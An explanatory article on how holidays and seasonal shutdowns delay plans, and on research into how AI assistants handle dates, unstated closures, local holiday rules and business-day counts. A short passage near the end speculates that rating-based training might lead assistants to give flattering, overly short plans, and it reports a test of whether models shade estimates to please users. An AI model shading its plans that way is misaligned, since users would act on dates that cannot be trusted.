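# Holidays, fiscal year-ends and seasonal shutdowns as hidden delays in plans written by AI assistants

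## Why the same plan takes longer from some start dates

Many plans depend on people the planner does not manage, such as a supplier making a part, a purchasing office approving an order or a court hearing a case. They keep their own timetables and at some times of year do no work on the plan at all, whether because of a public holiday, an August factory shutdown or a small firm's decision to send everyone on leave in the same fortnight. A plan that runs into a closure can take weeks longer than the same plan begun at another time, even if nobody works more slowly and nothing goes wrong. People who ask an AI assistant (a chat or agent product built on a large language model) for a plan face the same problem, because the assistant can only allow for closures it has information about.

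### One review, several start dates

Suppose a reviewer needs ten working days to check a design and is away from Monday 2 August to Friday 27 August 2027. If the review starts on Monday 19 July, it finishes on Friday 30 July. If it starts a week later, on Monday 26 July, the reviewer works five days before the break and five after it, and finishes on Friday 3 September, five weeks after the first finish date.

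The work takes ten working days from either start date, meaning days on which this particular reviewer works. The elapsed time, which counts every day from start to finish, including weekends and closures, is 12 days from the earlier start and 40 from the later one. The person waiting cares about the lead time, which is the elapsed time between asking for something and receiving it. A queue on the reviewer's desk would make the lead time longer still. To turn working days into dates, a planner needs the reviewer's working calendar, which lists the days on which the reviewer is available.

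Here is the same review from seven start dates, counting both the first day and the last:

| Review requested | Review finished | Elapsed days |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 12 July | Fri 23 July | 12 |
| Mon 19 July | Fri 30 July | 12 |
| Tue 20 July | Mon 30 August | 42 |
| Mon 26 July | Fri 3 September | 40 |
| Mon 2 August | Fri 10 September | 40 |
| Mon 16 August | Fri 10 September | 26 |
| Mon 30 August | Fri 10 September | 12 |

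The jump comes between 19 and 20 July. A request one day later leaves room for only nine working days before the closure, so the tenth waits until 30 August and the finish moves by a month. Once the closure has begun, hurrying gains nothing: a request sent on 2 August and one sent on 30 August both produce a review on 10 September. (All this assumes that the reviewer can stop halfway and pick the work up again. If the review has to run without a break, the 26 July start also ends on 10 September.)

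So "about two weeks" is a good estimate for a job that starts on 19 July but a bad one for a job that starts on 26 July. The estimate is incomplete without the start date and the party doing the work. A reviewer who stays open in August would finish the later job on 6 August. A reviewer in London with the same four-week closure would finish it on 6 September rather than 3 September, because 30 August 2027 is a bank holiday in England.

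The phrase "ten working days" doesn't specify which day counts as day one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator for freedom of information law, explains in *Time limits for compliance under the Freedom of Information Act (Section 10)* that day one is the first working day after a request arrives. If a reviewer counts that way and uses all ten days, a request received on 19 July would be returned on 30 August.

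The ICO warns public bodies that legal working days can also differ from the days when people are at work. Under the UK act, a bank holiday in any part of the United Kingdom is a non-working day in all of it, so St Patrick's Day does not count in England, even though offices there are open. Extra days on which a public body chooses to close do count. For periods set by EU acts, *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council* (1971) instead uses the public holidays of the member state or EU institution where someone has to act.

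The ICO guidance includes an example very similar to the ten-day review. A school receives an information request on Wednesday 26 July, closes for the summer on Friday 28 July and reopens on Monday 11 September. Schools normally have 20 school days to answer. Two of those fall before the holiday and eighteen after it, so the answer is due on Wednesday 4 October, ten weeks after the request. If the request had arrived in the middle of a term, the answer would have been due in four weeks.

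The law also sets an outer limit of 60 working days, which the ICO puts at 20 October. That count skips two August bank holidays, the Scottish one on the first Monday and the one the rest of the United Kingdom takes on the last Monday. Someone using only an English calendar would arrive at 19 October, a day too early.

Ordinary weekends can cause similar problems when a planner picks the wrong calendar. *Best Practice 4*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, gives a basic example. A task that needs four working days and starts on a Thursday ends on Tuesday, spanning six calendar days, but scheduling software set to a seven-day calendar ends it on Sunday.

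GAO's *Calendars* describes a Department of Homeland Security programme to pilot readers for transport workers' identity cards. Its schedule put 259 of 302 activities on a seven-day calendar with no holidays, though the people installing equipment or analysing results might not have been available at weekends. In an earlier version, several sites were due to finish submitting test data on Christmas Day. GAO calculated that the calendar showed about 28 percent more workdays than there were. That figure seems too low, because 28 percent is the share of all days that fall on weekends, while a 365-day year has 40 percent more days than its 261 weekdays. The larger figure fits GAO's illustration, in which a 60-day task planned as two months takes about three.

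Some steps continue during closures. UFPE's *Activity Duration Estimating*, a project-management guide on a Brazilian university's website, gives the example of concrete that needs four days to cure. This takes between two and four working days, depending on the weekday it starts, because concrete keeps curing over the weekend. Reviewers mostly don't work then, so a planner has to know which steps need a person.

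### Closures, slowdowns and random delay

Delays from outside parties come in three kinds, and each calls for different treatment.

The dates of a known closure are set before the plan begins, so the planner can look them up or ask. EU member states, for example, send their lists of public holidays to the European Commission, which publishes them. Finding out a factory's shutdown dates may take an email. In scheduling software, somebody has to enter these closures in the calendar as what GAO calls "exceptions", a category that covers both public holidays and plant shutdowns. GAO notes that a default calendar rarely has the national holidays right and contains no shutdown periods specific to the project.

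A slowdown is reduced output in the days or weeks around a closure. The office is open, but half the people who could sign the form are away. Nobody publishes the dates of a slowdown, so the planner has to estimate them from experience. GAO describes the period from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day in the United States as one of generally low productivity, and suggests a "probabilistic calendar", in which each day has less than a 100 percent chance of being a working day. If each weekday has a chance *p* of being a working day, a task of *n* working days takes *n*/*p* weekdays on average. The ten-day review would then take an average of 12.5 weekdays if *p* is 0.8, and 20 if *p* is 0.5.

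Not every process shows a seasonal effect, and long ones may hide it. *Is the information of systematic reviews published in nursing journals up-to-date?* compared papers submitted in holiday months (April, June to August, and December) with those submitted in other months. The median time from the last literature search to acceptance was 153 days for the holiday group and 152 for the others. A process that lasts five months will pass through at least one of those holiday months whenever it begins, so both groups probably met some absent editors and reviewers. A ten-day task can avoid a closure entirely, so its duration may depend more on the start date.

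Random delays are those whose timing and size nobody knows beforehand, such as a sick engineer, a lost parcel or a failed test. Planners allow for them by adding a buffer between the date they expect to finish and the date they promise. GAO's *Schedule Contingency* describes how to size the buffer by simulating the risks. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise chooses the date by which 80 percent of the simulated projects finish. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* gives the example of a house whose fixed task durations add up to a finish on 10 February. When the durations can vary, the chance of finishing by that date is about 7 percent, and a builder who wanted 70 percent certainty would promise 2 March.

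Planning advice often groups disruptions whose dates are known with ones that can't be predicted. The University of Michigan, for instance, recommends a timeline that allows for "scheduled disruptions, such as holidays and illness", although people rarely know in advance when they will be ill.

### Why a buffer does not replace looking up the dates

It is tempting to skip the lookup and add a bit of time to everything. The ten-day review shows what is wrong with that.

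If the reviewer's August closure is the only holiday counted, it causes no delay for 232 of the 261 weekdays in 2027 on which a review could start. For the other 29 (the nine weekdays from 20 to 30 July and the twenty weekdays of the closure itself), it adds between one and twenty working days. The average delay across all 261 start dates is about a day and a half. A buffer of that size is unnecessary for eight start dates out of nine and far too short for most of the rest. A buffer long enough for the worst case would be twenty working days, which would triple the estimate for a review that starts in March.

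A buffer spreads a delay over cases that the planner cannot tell apart, but once the start date is fixed, the planner can tell whether a closure will interrupt the work. GAO recommends holding the buffer in one block at the end of the schedule because nobody knows in advance which risks will occur or how large their effects will be. Neither reason applies to a closure with published dates. If the closure uses up the buffer, no time is left for unpredictable delays, such as an engineer falling sick.

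Looking up the date also lets the planner prepare for the closure, which someone who has only added 20 percent won't discover until the out-of-office reply arrives. A planner who knows about 2 August can send the design on 19 July, find a second reviewer, or ask whether a colleague covers the desk.

Plans still need buffers. A plan that starts on 19 July finishes on the last day before the closure, so one day of illness would delay the finish to 30 August. A sensible planner would enter the closure in the calendar first and then add a buffer for random delay. Near a closure, that may mean starting some days earlier than the count of working days requires.

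### The planning fallacy, and how a missed closure differs

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they remember earlier ones running late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy and attributed it to thinking through the steps of the current project while neglecting how long similar projects took. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than half had finished even by the date they gave for the worst case.

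A missed closure can look like an optimistic estimate because both make work arrive late, but a missed closure also involves a missing fact. A planner may judge the reviewer's speed correctly and still be four weeks out because nobody mentioned the August closure. Optimism about one's own work doesn't explain that error very well, since the closures belong to other people, and Buehler and colleagues found in one experiment that people overestimated how long other people's tasks would take.

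The standard remedy, which Kahneman and Tversky recommend, is to ask how long similar projects usually last instead of imagining what might go wrong with this one. They add that including a "slippage factor" is rarely enough, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the first guess. Their advice is good for random delays, but it can miss a seasonal closure. The ten-day review takes two weeks from 232 of 261 start dates, so a planner who asks how long it usually takes will get an answer of two weeks. Past cases show the closure only if they began at the same time of year.

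### What an assistant has to go on

People who ask an assistant for a plan often don't say when it starts or where the other parties are. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out of a request whatever seems obvious to them. Today's date and their own country usually seem obvious. Some of the missing detail comes up later in the conversation. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a study of people planning with ChatGPT, one participant mentioned a flight's 10 pm arrival only while refining the route of a trip to Yellowstone.

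An assistant can get the start date from the user or from a timestamp in its instructions, which is how a language model learns the current time, according to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026). It is less likely to learn about a reviewer's August closure this way, because the user may not know about it either, so someone has to find the reviewer's calendar.

That makes at least two missing facts, and models seem to be poor at judging how many they lack. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and other models, since overtaken by newer ones, on problems with a known number of missing facts. The models noticed that something was missing but tended to underestimate how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. These were puzzles, so the result is only a hint about project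 plans, but an assistant could make a similar mistake by asking when the review starts and nothing else. If told "26 July", it would promise the result for 6 August, four weeks before the reviewer could deliver it.

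## What assistants leave out when nobody mentions holidays

An assistant that knows the review starts on 26 July could still keep the plan on track by asking, unprompted, whether the reviewer will be away in August, or by warning that many people are. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether assistants do this. A direct test would use requests whose dates run into a closure but don't mention it, and count how many of the resulting plans do. Existing studies measure related abilities, mostly on trips and puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about project plans.

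*PACE* (2026) has the closest design. It pairs ordinary requests to an assistant with a short paragraph of background. In some pairs the background conflicts with the request, and the request must not hint at the conflict. Some conflicts concern timing, and others involve temporary access restrictions or announced operating constraints, which are similar to closures. But the background contains the conflicting fact, and the explanation that goes with each pair may use only facts stated there, so a model can find the conflict by reading carefully. To catch a real August closure, a model would usually have to know about it already, look it up or ask.

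### Stated and unstated constraints

The best current models handle constraints stated in the request very well. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 planning problems in Bangla about clinics, ferries, exams and other everyday matters in Bangladesh, with every rule stated in the prompt. The model has to produce a plan or answer that none exists. About a quarter of the problems have no solution, often by a narrow margin. In one problem, a student has to print her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00 and then travel to the exam centre. Printing takes 10 minutes and the trip takes 25, so she can make it if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30.

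OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recognised all the impossible requests among the easy problems and 99 percent of those among the hard ones. Its only miss was a plan that exceeded a budget of 61,799 taka by one taka. It also got 98.4 percent of the possible plans right. In two of its few mistakes, it scheduled a check for a later working day although an earlier one was free. The weaker GPT-6 Luna was worse at building plans than at spotting impossible ones, and got 96 percent of the easy plans right but only 69 percent of the hard ones.

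So if a user writes that the reviewer is away from 2 to 27 August, a strong assistant will very probably plan around it. The next section covers how accurately assistants count the days. *BANGLAPLAN* can't show what happens when the user doesn't mention a closure, because each prompt states that its names, dates and rules are fictional. A model that planned around a real Bangladeshi public holiday would risk getting the answer wrong.

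Models do much worse on needs that a request implies but doesn't state. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI agents (models that can use tools such as search) on planning trips from a database of invented flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Most requests name a type of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "disabled traveler", and leave the agent to work out which facilities that person needs. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6, failed to meet those needs in full on 53.7 percent of the tasks where they applied. Its next most frequent failure was leaving too little time to get from one stop to the next, on 13.3 percent. Missing unstated needs was one of the two most frequent failures for each of the 15 agents.

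These two figures make a fairer comparison than *TREK* and *BANGLAPLAN* do, because they come from the same model planning the same kind of trip. A request for a delivery schedule from "our supplier in Milan" is similar to the *TREK* requests in that it names the place and leaves the assistant to work out that the factory may shut in August.

The 53.7 percent probably overstates how often an agent forgets something important. A plan gets full marks only if it includes a suitable facility for each type of traveller, in each city and for each kind of booking, so one wrong hotel can make the plan for a long trip fail. The researchers also fixed the list of suitable facilities in advance, so an agent with a different but reasonable idea of what an elderly traveller needs would fail too.

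In *TREK*, each visit to an attraction also has to fall within its opening hours, a constraint much closer to a holiday closure. The hours come from the database rather than the user, yet GPT-5.6 kept to them on at least 86.7 percent of the trips. The agent's search results showed both opening hours and hotel facilities, so visibility alone doesn't explain why it handled them differently. Perhaps it did better on opening hours because a museum visit obviously depends on them, whereas a planner has to think about the guest to see why a hotel's facilities matter. If so, an assistant that has opened a supplier's holiday calendar will usually respect it, but it will be harder to get the assistant to open the calendar when nobody has mentioned holidays.

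### When the model knows about the holiday and still misses it

A model can fail to account for a holiday even when the prompt mentions it. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) asked models to forecast quantities such as road traffic or cash withdrawals from past values and a written description. The models first had to explain how the description should change the forecast. In one task, about a Californian freeway around the Fourth of July, the description gave the date of the holiday and said that traffic usually falls on holidays. Llama 3.2-3B, a very small model, expected lower traffic in one version of the task. In another version, which also named the weekdays, its explanation didn't mention the holiday and said only that it would use the historical data to train and test a forecasting model.

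The same model, Llama 3.2-3B, had trouble with an interruption similar to a ten-day closure. A cash machine in England ran out of money on 24 November and stayed empty for ten days, so the right forecast was zero withdrawals up to and including 3 December. The model described a temporary reduction that ended on 30 November. A planner who made that mistake about a factory would expect slow deliveries for a week instead of none for ten days. The larger Qwen2.5-32B got both the zero and the end date right.

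Models with more than 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) explained the effect of the description correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 45 percent for models with fewer than 7 billion. These rates cover heat waves, maintenance and other events as well as holidays. The main commercial assistants run on much more capable models than Llama 3.2-3B, so its error about the Fourth of July is weak evidence about them.

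Another failure persisted in large models. In 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the improvement required, a model explained the effect correctly but its forecast improved little or not at all. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performers in the study, did this too. Similarly, a holiday warning in an assistant's plan doesn't prove that the dates allow for the holiday. The plan could note that the supplier closes in August and still schedule a delivery for 12 August.

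Past closures also caused errors. Some of the data contained stretches of zeros from maintenance, which a forecaster should exclude when estimating the normal level. Mishandling these zeros accounted for 28 percent of the incorrect explanations, and even the most capable models often made this mistake. Similarly, someone who gives an assistant last year's delivery records, including August, could get a distorted estimate of the normal lead time.

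The phrasing of a request can also matter. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents scheduling problems both as bare statements with labels such as "Task A" and as natural conversations between two colleagues. In one problem, Olivia and Liam are designing a shock absorber for a radio-controlled truck and start on Saturday 11 September. Olivia works only on weekdays and is away on Monday 13 September, while Liam has to rest after working two days in a row. The earliest they can finish is Tuesday 14 September.

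A model worked this out correctly from the bare version. In the conversation, which took place on 7 September, the project was due to start "this Saturday". But when working from the conversation, the model scheduled the work for 7 to 9 September, finishing two days before the project was due to start.

On average, the conversations lowered accuracy less than this example suggests. For problems lasting up to a week, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 94.6 percent correct on the bare versions to 86.4 percent on the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 81.3 to 78.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 86 percent. All three models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best.

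Five people each solved ten problems from the conversations alone and got the expected answer every time, so badly written conversations probably don't explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced less reasoning for the conversations, averaging about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) versus 7,400 for the bare versions. People usually ask for plans in ordinary language, so scores on bare problems may somewhat overstate how well assistants do in practice.

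### Why closures might go missing

Sometimes an assistant can't know whether a holiday will delay a plan, because the user has given neither a start date nor a location.

Models also depend heavily on the information about time in their input. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long they had spent on a task they had just finished. When the researchers removed the time cues from the record of the work, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1.

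But missing information can't be the whole explanation. The agents in *TREK* knew the type of traveller and could see the facilities, but still often booked something unsuitable. The model that scheduled Olivia and Liam had a start date but used the date of the conversation instead. An assistant that lacks a date can also ask for it, although in the puzzles described earlier, models tended to underestimate how many facts they were missing.

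Assistants may also repeat typical durations from their training text. A web page that gives two weeks for a design review rarely includes the time of year. An assistant that repeats this figure would be right for most of the year but badly wrong in late July, when many people are on holiday.

Some evidence suggests that models fall back on typical human durations. Garikaparthi asked models how many seconds they would need for tasks such as writing or debugging code. The median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, and the models often predicted minutes, as if for a person, when the work took them seconds. Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 eleven pairs of tasks in which the one with the harder label was quicker. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two pairs, apparently because it judged duration by how difficult the work sounded. These were the models'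 own tasks, though. It is conjecture that training text mostly leaves out closures and that assistants repeat the omission in project plans.

A third suspicion is that models are simply optimistic. The main evidence for this comes from Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, who asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed, such as a project, an exam or a business, and separately for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama calculate a score from them:

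score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had positive scores, which the paper counts as optimism, ranging from 4.2 to 16.6 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below zero, at −5.1 and −7.7.

This is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks. The formula amounts to adding the two answers and subtracting 100, so swapping the answers makes no difference. A model that answers 60 for success and 50 for failure scores +10, and so does a model that answers 50 for success and 60 for failure. A model that gave every project a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure would score zero, however many of the projects failed. A positive score shows that the model has put at least one of the two chances too high, which needn't be the chance of success. (The paper also defines a separate figure for each answer, which could help to tell these cases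 apart, but the count of fourteen rests on the combined score.)

*OptimismBench* measures probabilities, and the evidence on time estimates mostly shows the opposite bias. GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated how long their own tasks would take, although two small open models in Garikaparthi's study underestimated. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer agents also mostly overestimated their own running time, and called this the reverse of the planning fallacy in people.

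A model could still overestimate its own running time and underestimate a factory's, just as people can make opposite errors about their own tasks and other people's. But general optimism should make plans too short all year round. If an assistant's plans are accurate in March but four weeks too short in late July, it is more likely that the assistant left out a closure than that it was too optimistic in general.

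When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to compensate, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points. When a scenario stated the actual success rate, all the models reported that rate and scored zero. This suggests that giving an assistant the closure dates will help more than asking it to be cautious.

The last explanation is that companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer a short, encouraging plan to one with a four-week gap. A rater who doesn't know about the reviewer's closure can't see that the shorter plan is wrong. This is plausible, but it is conjecture, and the little evidence on it is mixed.

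Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training raised the scores of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points and lowered those of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16. If raters everywhere rewarded good news, we might expect both families' scores to move in the same direction, but this training involves more than ratings, and the score has the weakness described above.

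Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether models give rosier estimates to please the person asking. When they reworded the scenarios to be about "you" or "your friend" instead of a stranger, the estimates of the two models they tried changed by less than two points. This is slight evidence against the idea that assistants shade their answers to encourage the user, but estimating someone's chances is very different from writing a project plan with dates.

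## How accurately assistants handle dates and holidays when asked

An assistant that is asked about holidays can still get the dates wrong. To work out when a reviewer will return a design, it needs today's date, the holiday rules in the reviewer's country, the dates of holidays that move each year, and a correct count of working days. A mistake in any of these can make the finish date wrong. If an assistant got each of the four right 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, it would get all four right in about 81 percent of plans.

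Researchers have tested these skills separately, mostly on models that are now outdated. The results are a better guide to which steps go wrong than to how often current assistants make these errors.

### Today's date

A language model has no clock, so it has to get the date from the user, a tool or the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's first message).

A model that isn't given the date responds as if the present were roughly when its training data end. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by asking models for the current year. They also gave the models openings such as "In 2027 there", for many years, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "will". The model's implied present is the year at which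 the past tense is no longer more likely. For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the instruction-training data.

If a model is wrong about the current year, even by one, it can give the wrong date for a holiday. Lunar New Year fell on 17 February in 2026 and falls on 6 February in 2027. If a user asks in December 2026 for next year's date and the model assumes it is 2025, its answer will be 11 days late. Weekdays also shift, so 2 August is a Sunday in 2026 and a Monday in 2027.

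Stating the year in the system prompt corrects some models' direct answers about the year, but not others'. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. Qwen3.5-27B gave the stated year every time, while Gemma3-27B did so for only 30 percent of the years. The choice of verb was harder to change, matching the stated year 53 percent of the time in Qwen3.5-27B and less than 40 percent in every other model.

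The failure rates probably overstate the problem for a commercial assistant, because these models are small and most of the years are much further from the present than a real date would be. Still, a model can state the new year correctly while using grammar that fits the old one.

A long gap in a conversation causes a different problem, because the old messages stay the same while the dates in them pass. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand, and returns to the conversation on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The assistant should notice that the appointment has passed and ask what happened.

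Su and colleagues gave five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, conversations in Chinese about events such as visa interviews and thesis defences. They kept each conversation and question the same and moved a virtual clock to dates before the event and to 30 and 120 days after it, collecting 940 answers in total.

The models reliably checked the clock and often noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, yet many answers still told the user to prepare for the event. Giving them the current date more directly reduced this error, and a note saying that the event date had passed eliminated it. The note contained the conclusion the models were failing to use, so its success isn't surprising, but it does show that they had more trouble applying the date than finding it. When they stopped treating the event as upcoming, they often assumed instead that it had taken place,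 although nothing in the conversation confirmed this.

Both mistakes could affect a project plan. Suppose a user and an assistant agree in June 2027 that the design must reach the reviewer by 19 July, and the user returns to the conversation on 26 July. The assistant might repeat the advice to send it by 19 July, or it might assume that the user sent the design on time and promise the review for 30 July. It should first ask whether the user sent the design.

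An assistant also has to judge when to recheck something it looked up earlier. Factory shutdown dates it found in March may have changed by July. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied this judgment in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using 1,864 conversations set in 76 situations, ranging from archives that hardly ever change to share prices that change within seconds. In each conversation, the assistant has already used a tool, for instance to look up a price or make a booking, and the user asks a follow-up question after a short, medium or long gap.

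For each version, at least five people judged whether the assistant should use the tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of two percentages: how often it used the tool when people thought it should, and how often it didn't when people thought it needn't. A model that always used the tool, or never did, would score 50 percent.

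The best of the 18 models scored just over 55 percent without timestamps on the messages, and none scored above 65 percent with them. The timestamps made most models use the tool more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Models also used it more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been judging the age of the information by the number of messages. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in less than 4 percent of cases.

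The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. A short reminder to consider the elapsed time made little difference, but detailed rules with examples clearly improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were among the most advanced models tested. Stronger models may therefore do better now, at least with good instructions. The study measured only whether models decided to check again, so a model could score badly and still read a holiday calendar correctly.

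### Local rules

Even with the correct date, an assistant needs to use the right country's rules. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested which country models assume when none is specified. Its test set, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, with 2,156 answers for different countries. The questions include "When does the fiscal year start?" (the twelve months for which an organisation budgets) and "How many public holidays are there?". None of them names a country, so the language is the only clue.

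The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When asked in languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in 50 percent of responses on average, although that answer matched the local one in only 26 percent of cases. The gap between the two figures was close to zero for Falcon 3 and reached 42 points for Grok 4.

In 17.5 percent of all responses, the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In another 8.7 percent, it chose from several valid local answers the one that matched the United States. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number answered 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain. Only 6.5 percent of responses replaced the local answer with the American one, as when a model answered a question in French with the signing date of the US Constitution.

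Five of the 44 questions are in the "Holiday and Calendar" category. Besides the two above, they cover which days form the weekend, which day the working week starts and when middle-school pupils go back to school. The American answer appeared in 66.6 percent of responses, compared with an expected 47.2 percent. The expected figure is high because many countries share some American arrangements, such as a weekend on Saturday and Sunday. The gap of about 19 points was larger than for questions about law (5 points) but smaller than for questions about the state and country, such as the currency or emergency phone number (30 points).

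The 66.6 percent includes responses in which the American answer was also the local one, and responses that listed the rules of several countries, including the United States, so it is not an error rate. When a question names no country, such a list may be the best reply other than asking which country the user means.

Small differences in local rules can change a finish date. In Israel, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, a reviewer who starts a review of ten working days on Monday 12 July 2027 finishes on Sunday 25 July. An assistant that assumed a Monday-to-Friday week would give the finish date as Friday 23 July.

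Models also favoured some countries over others that share the same language. In English, the United States appeared more often than its share of the answers would suggest, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa appeared less often. In French, models favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In general, they favoured countries with more speakers of the language. A buyer in New Zealand who asks when schools go back may therefore get a date in the northern hemisphere's late summer, about half a year away from the start of the New Zealand school year.

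Naming the country removes the ambiguity but not every error. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with the country stated. Among models that then got more than 70 percent right, American answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. A more accurate model could still give fewer American answers overall, because it makes fewer mistakes.

In the main test, the models received only the question. A commercial assistant may also receive the user's location, which helps with the user's own holidays but could mislead it about those of a supplier abroad.

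### Holidays that move

Some holidays, such as Lunar New Year and the Islamic holidays, fall on a different Gregorian date each year because they follow another calendar. An assistant has to remember the date for the right year, calculate it or look it up.

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka, India's national calendar. A typical question gives today's date and asks for the Gregorian date of a festival a few years later. Others ask what the date will be in another calendar after a number of days or weeks. The researchers set "today" to 1 July in every fifth year from 1960 to 2060 and generated 1,780 questions for each of the 21 dates, or 37,380 in total.

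Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 34.5 percent accuracy on questions that required converting dates between calendars. They did much worse with future dates, which are the ones a plan needs, than with past dates. Accuracy was also 4 to 17 points lower for conversions into the Gregorian calendar, such as finding the date of Lunar New Year, than for conversions out of it.

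Other features of the test make the average hard to apply to plans. Four of the six models did 3 to 13 points better on festivals than on arbitrary dates. Miao and colleagues suggest this is probably because training text often mentions festival dates. A planner who asks about a well-known holiday may thus get a better answer than the average implies. But half of the question templates are yes-or-no questions about whether a given date is right, and the correct answer is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100 percent on them. On average, the six models scored 19 points higher on these questions than on questions that required a date, so the overall average overstates how well they could produce one.

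The test also leaves out some holidays that planners often encounter. Its Gregorian festivals, such as Christmas and Halloween, all have fixed dates, so it doesn't cover Easter. It has no Hebrew or Indian festivals either.

Miao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a calendar tool. The model wrote a short program that sent a date or festival name to the tool, which returned the equivalent dates in all six calendars. Using the results, GPT-4o answered 95.31 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 59.29 percent without the tool, and GPT-4o with web search scored 43.69 percent.

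The 95.31 percent may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because the researchers used the same calendar tool to produce the correct answers. If the tool had a wrong date for a festival, GPT-4o would have got credit for repeating it. The experiment shows that a model can use a calendar tool reliably, but it doesn't test whether the tool's dates are right. That matters most for Islamic holidays, whose official dates in many countries depend on a sighting of the new moon and can differ by a day from calculated ones.

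Web search probably works better for ordinary holiday questions than it did here, because many web pages give the date of Lunar New Year in 2027, but few give the Persian date six weeks after a particular day in 2045.

Documents from Japan often number years by imperial era, so 2027 is Reiwa 9, and this can cause trouble for assistants. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that the leading models of the time and models built for Japanese could do basic conversions, but most models struggled with more complex tasks and gave inconsistent results.

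GPT-4o and o1 are now far behind the best models, and published scores on these conversions are hard to find for the strongest models of late 2026. A current assistant may well do much better from memory, but looking up a date is still safer when it determines whether a factory is open. A later section explains how to supply dates and tools.

### Counting working days

An assistant that knows the holidays still has to count business days correctly. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a test of calendar and clock arithmetic that includes adding 5 to 15 business days to a date. Counting starts with the next weekday as day one and skips only weekends. The paper lists regional holidays among the test's exclusions.

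Skipping only weekends can give the wrong date even for a simple request. Suppose a London office has ten working days to answer a request it receives on Monday 14 December 2026. The benchmark's rule counts 15 December as day one and Monday 28 December as day ten. But Christmas Day is a Friday that year, and 28 December is a bank holiday because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday. The tenth working day is therefore Wednesday 30 December, and the benchmark would mark a model wrong for giving that date.

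The benchmark has one set of questions that a program generated from templates and another of 500 more realistic questions that GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. On the realistic set, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano got 73.2 percent right and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8 percent. The small open models scored between 10.2 and 28 percent, excluding one that mostly repeated the question. Only 60 of the 500 questions concern business days. The rest cover topics such as summer time changes, the international date line and week numbers, so the overall scores don't show how accurately the models count business days.

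Three small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, have separate results for business days on the template questions. None got more than 3 percent right, even with instructions explaining the rules and the answer format.

That result probably overstates the problem. The correct answer is a full timestamp with the time of day and the offset from universal time, so a model that found the right day but gave London's summer offset for a winter date would get no credit. The researchers also limited answers to 128 tokens where they could, which leaves little room to count through three weeks day by day. An assistant writing a plan normally has far more room.

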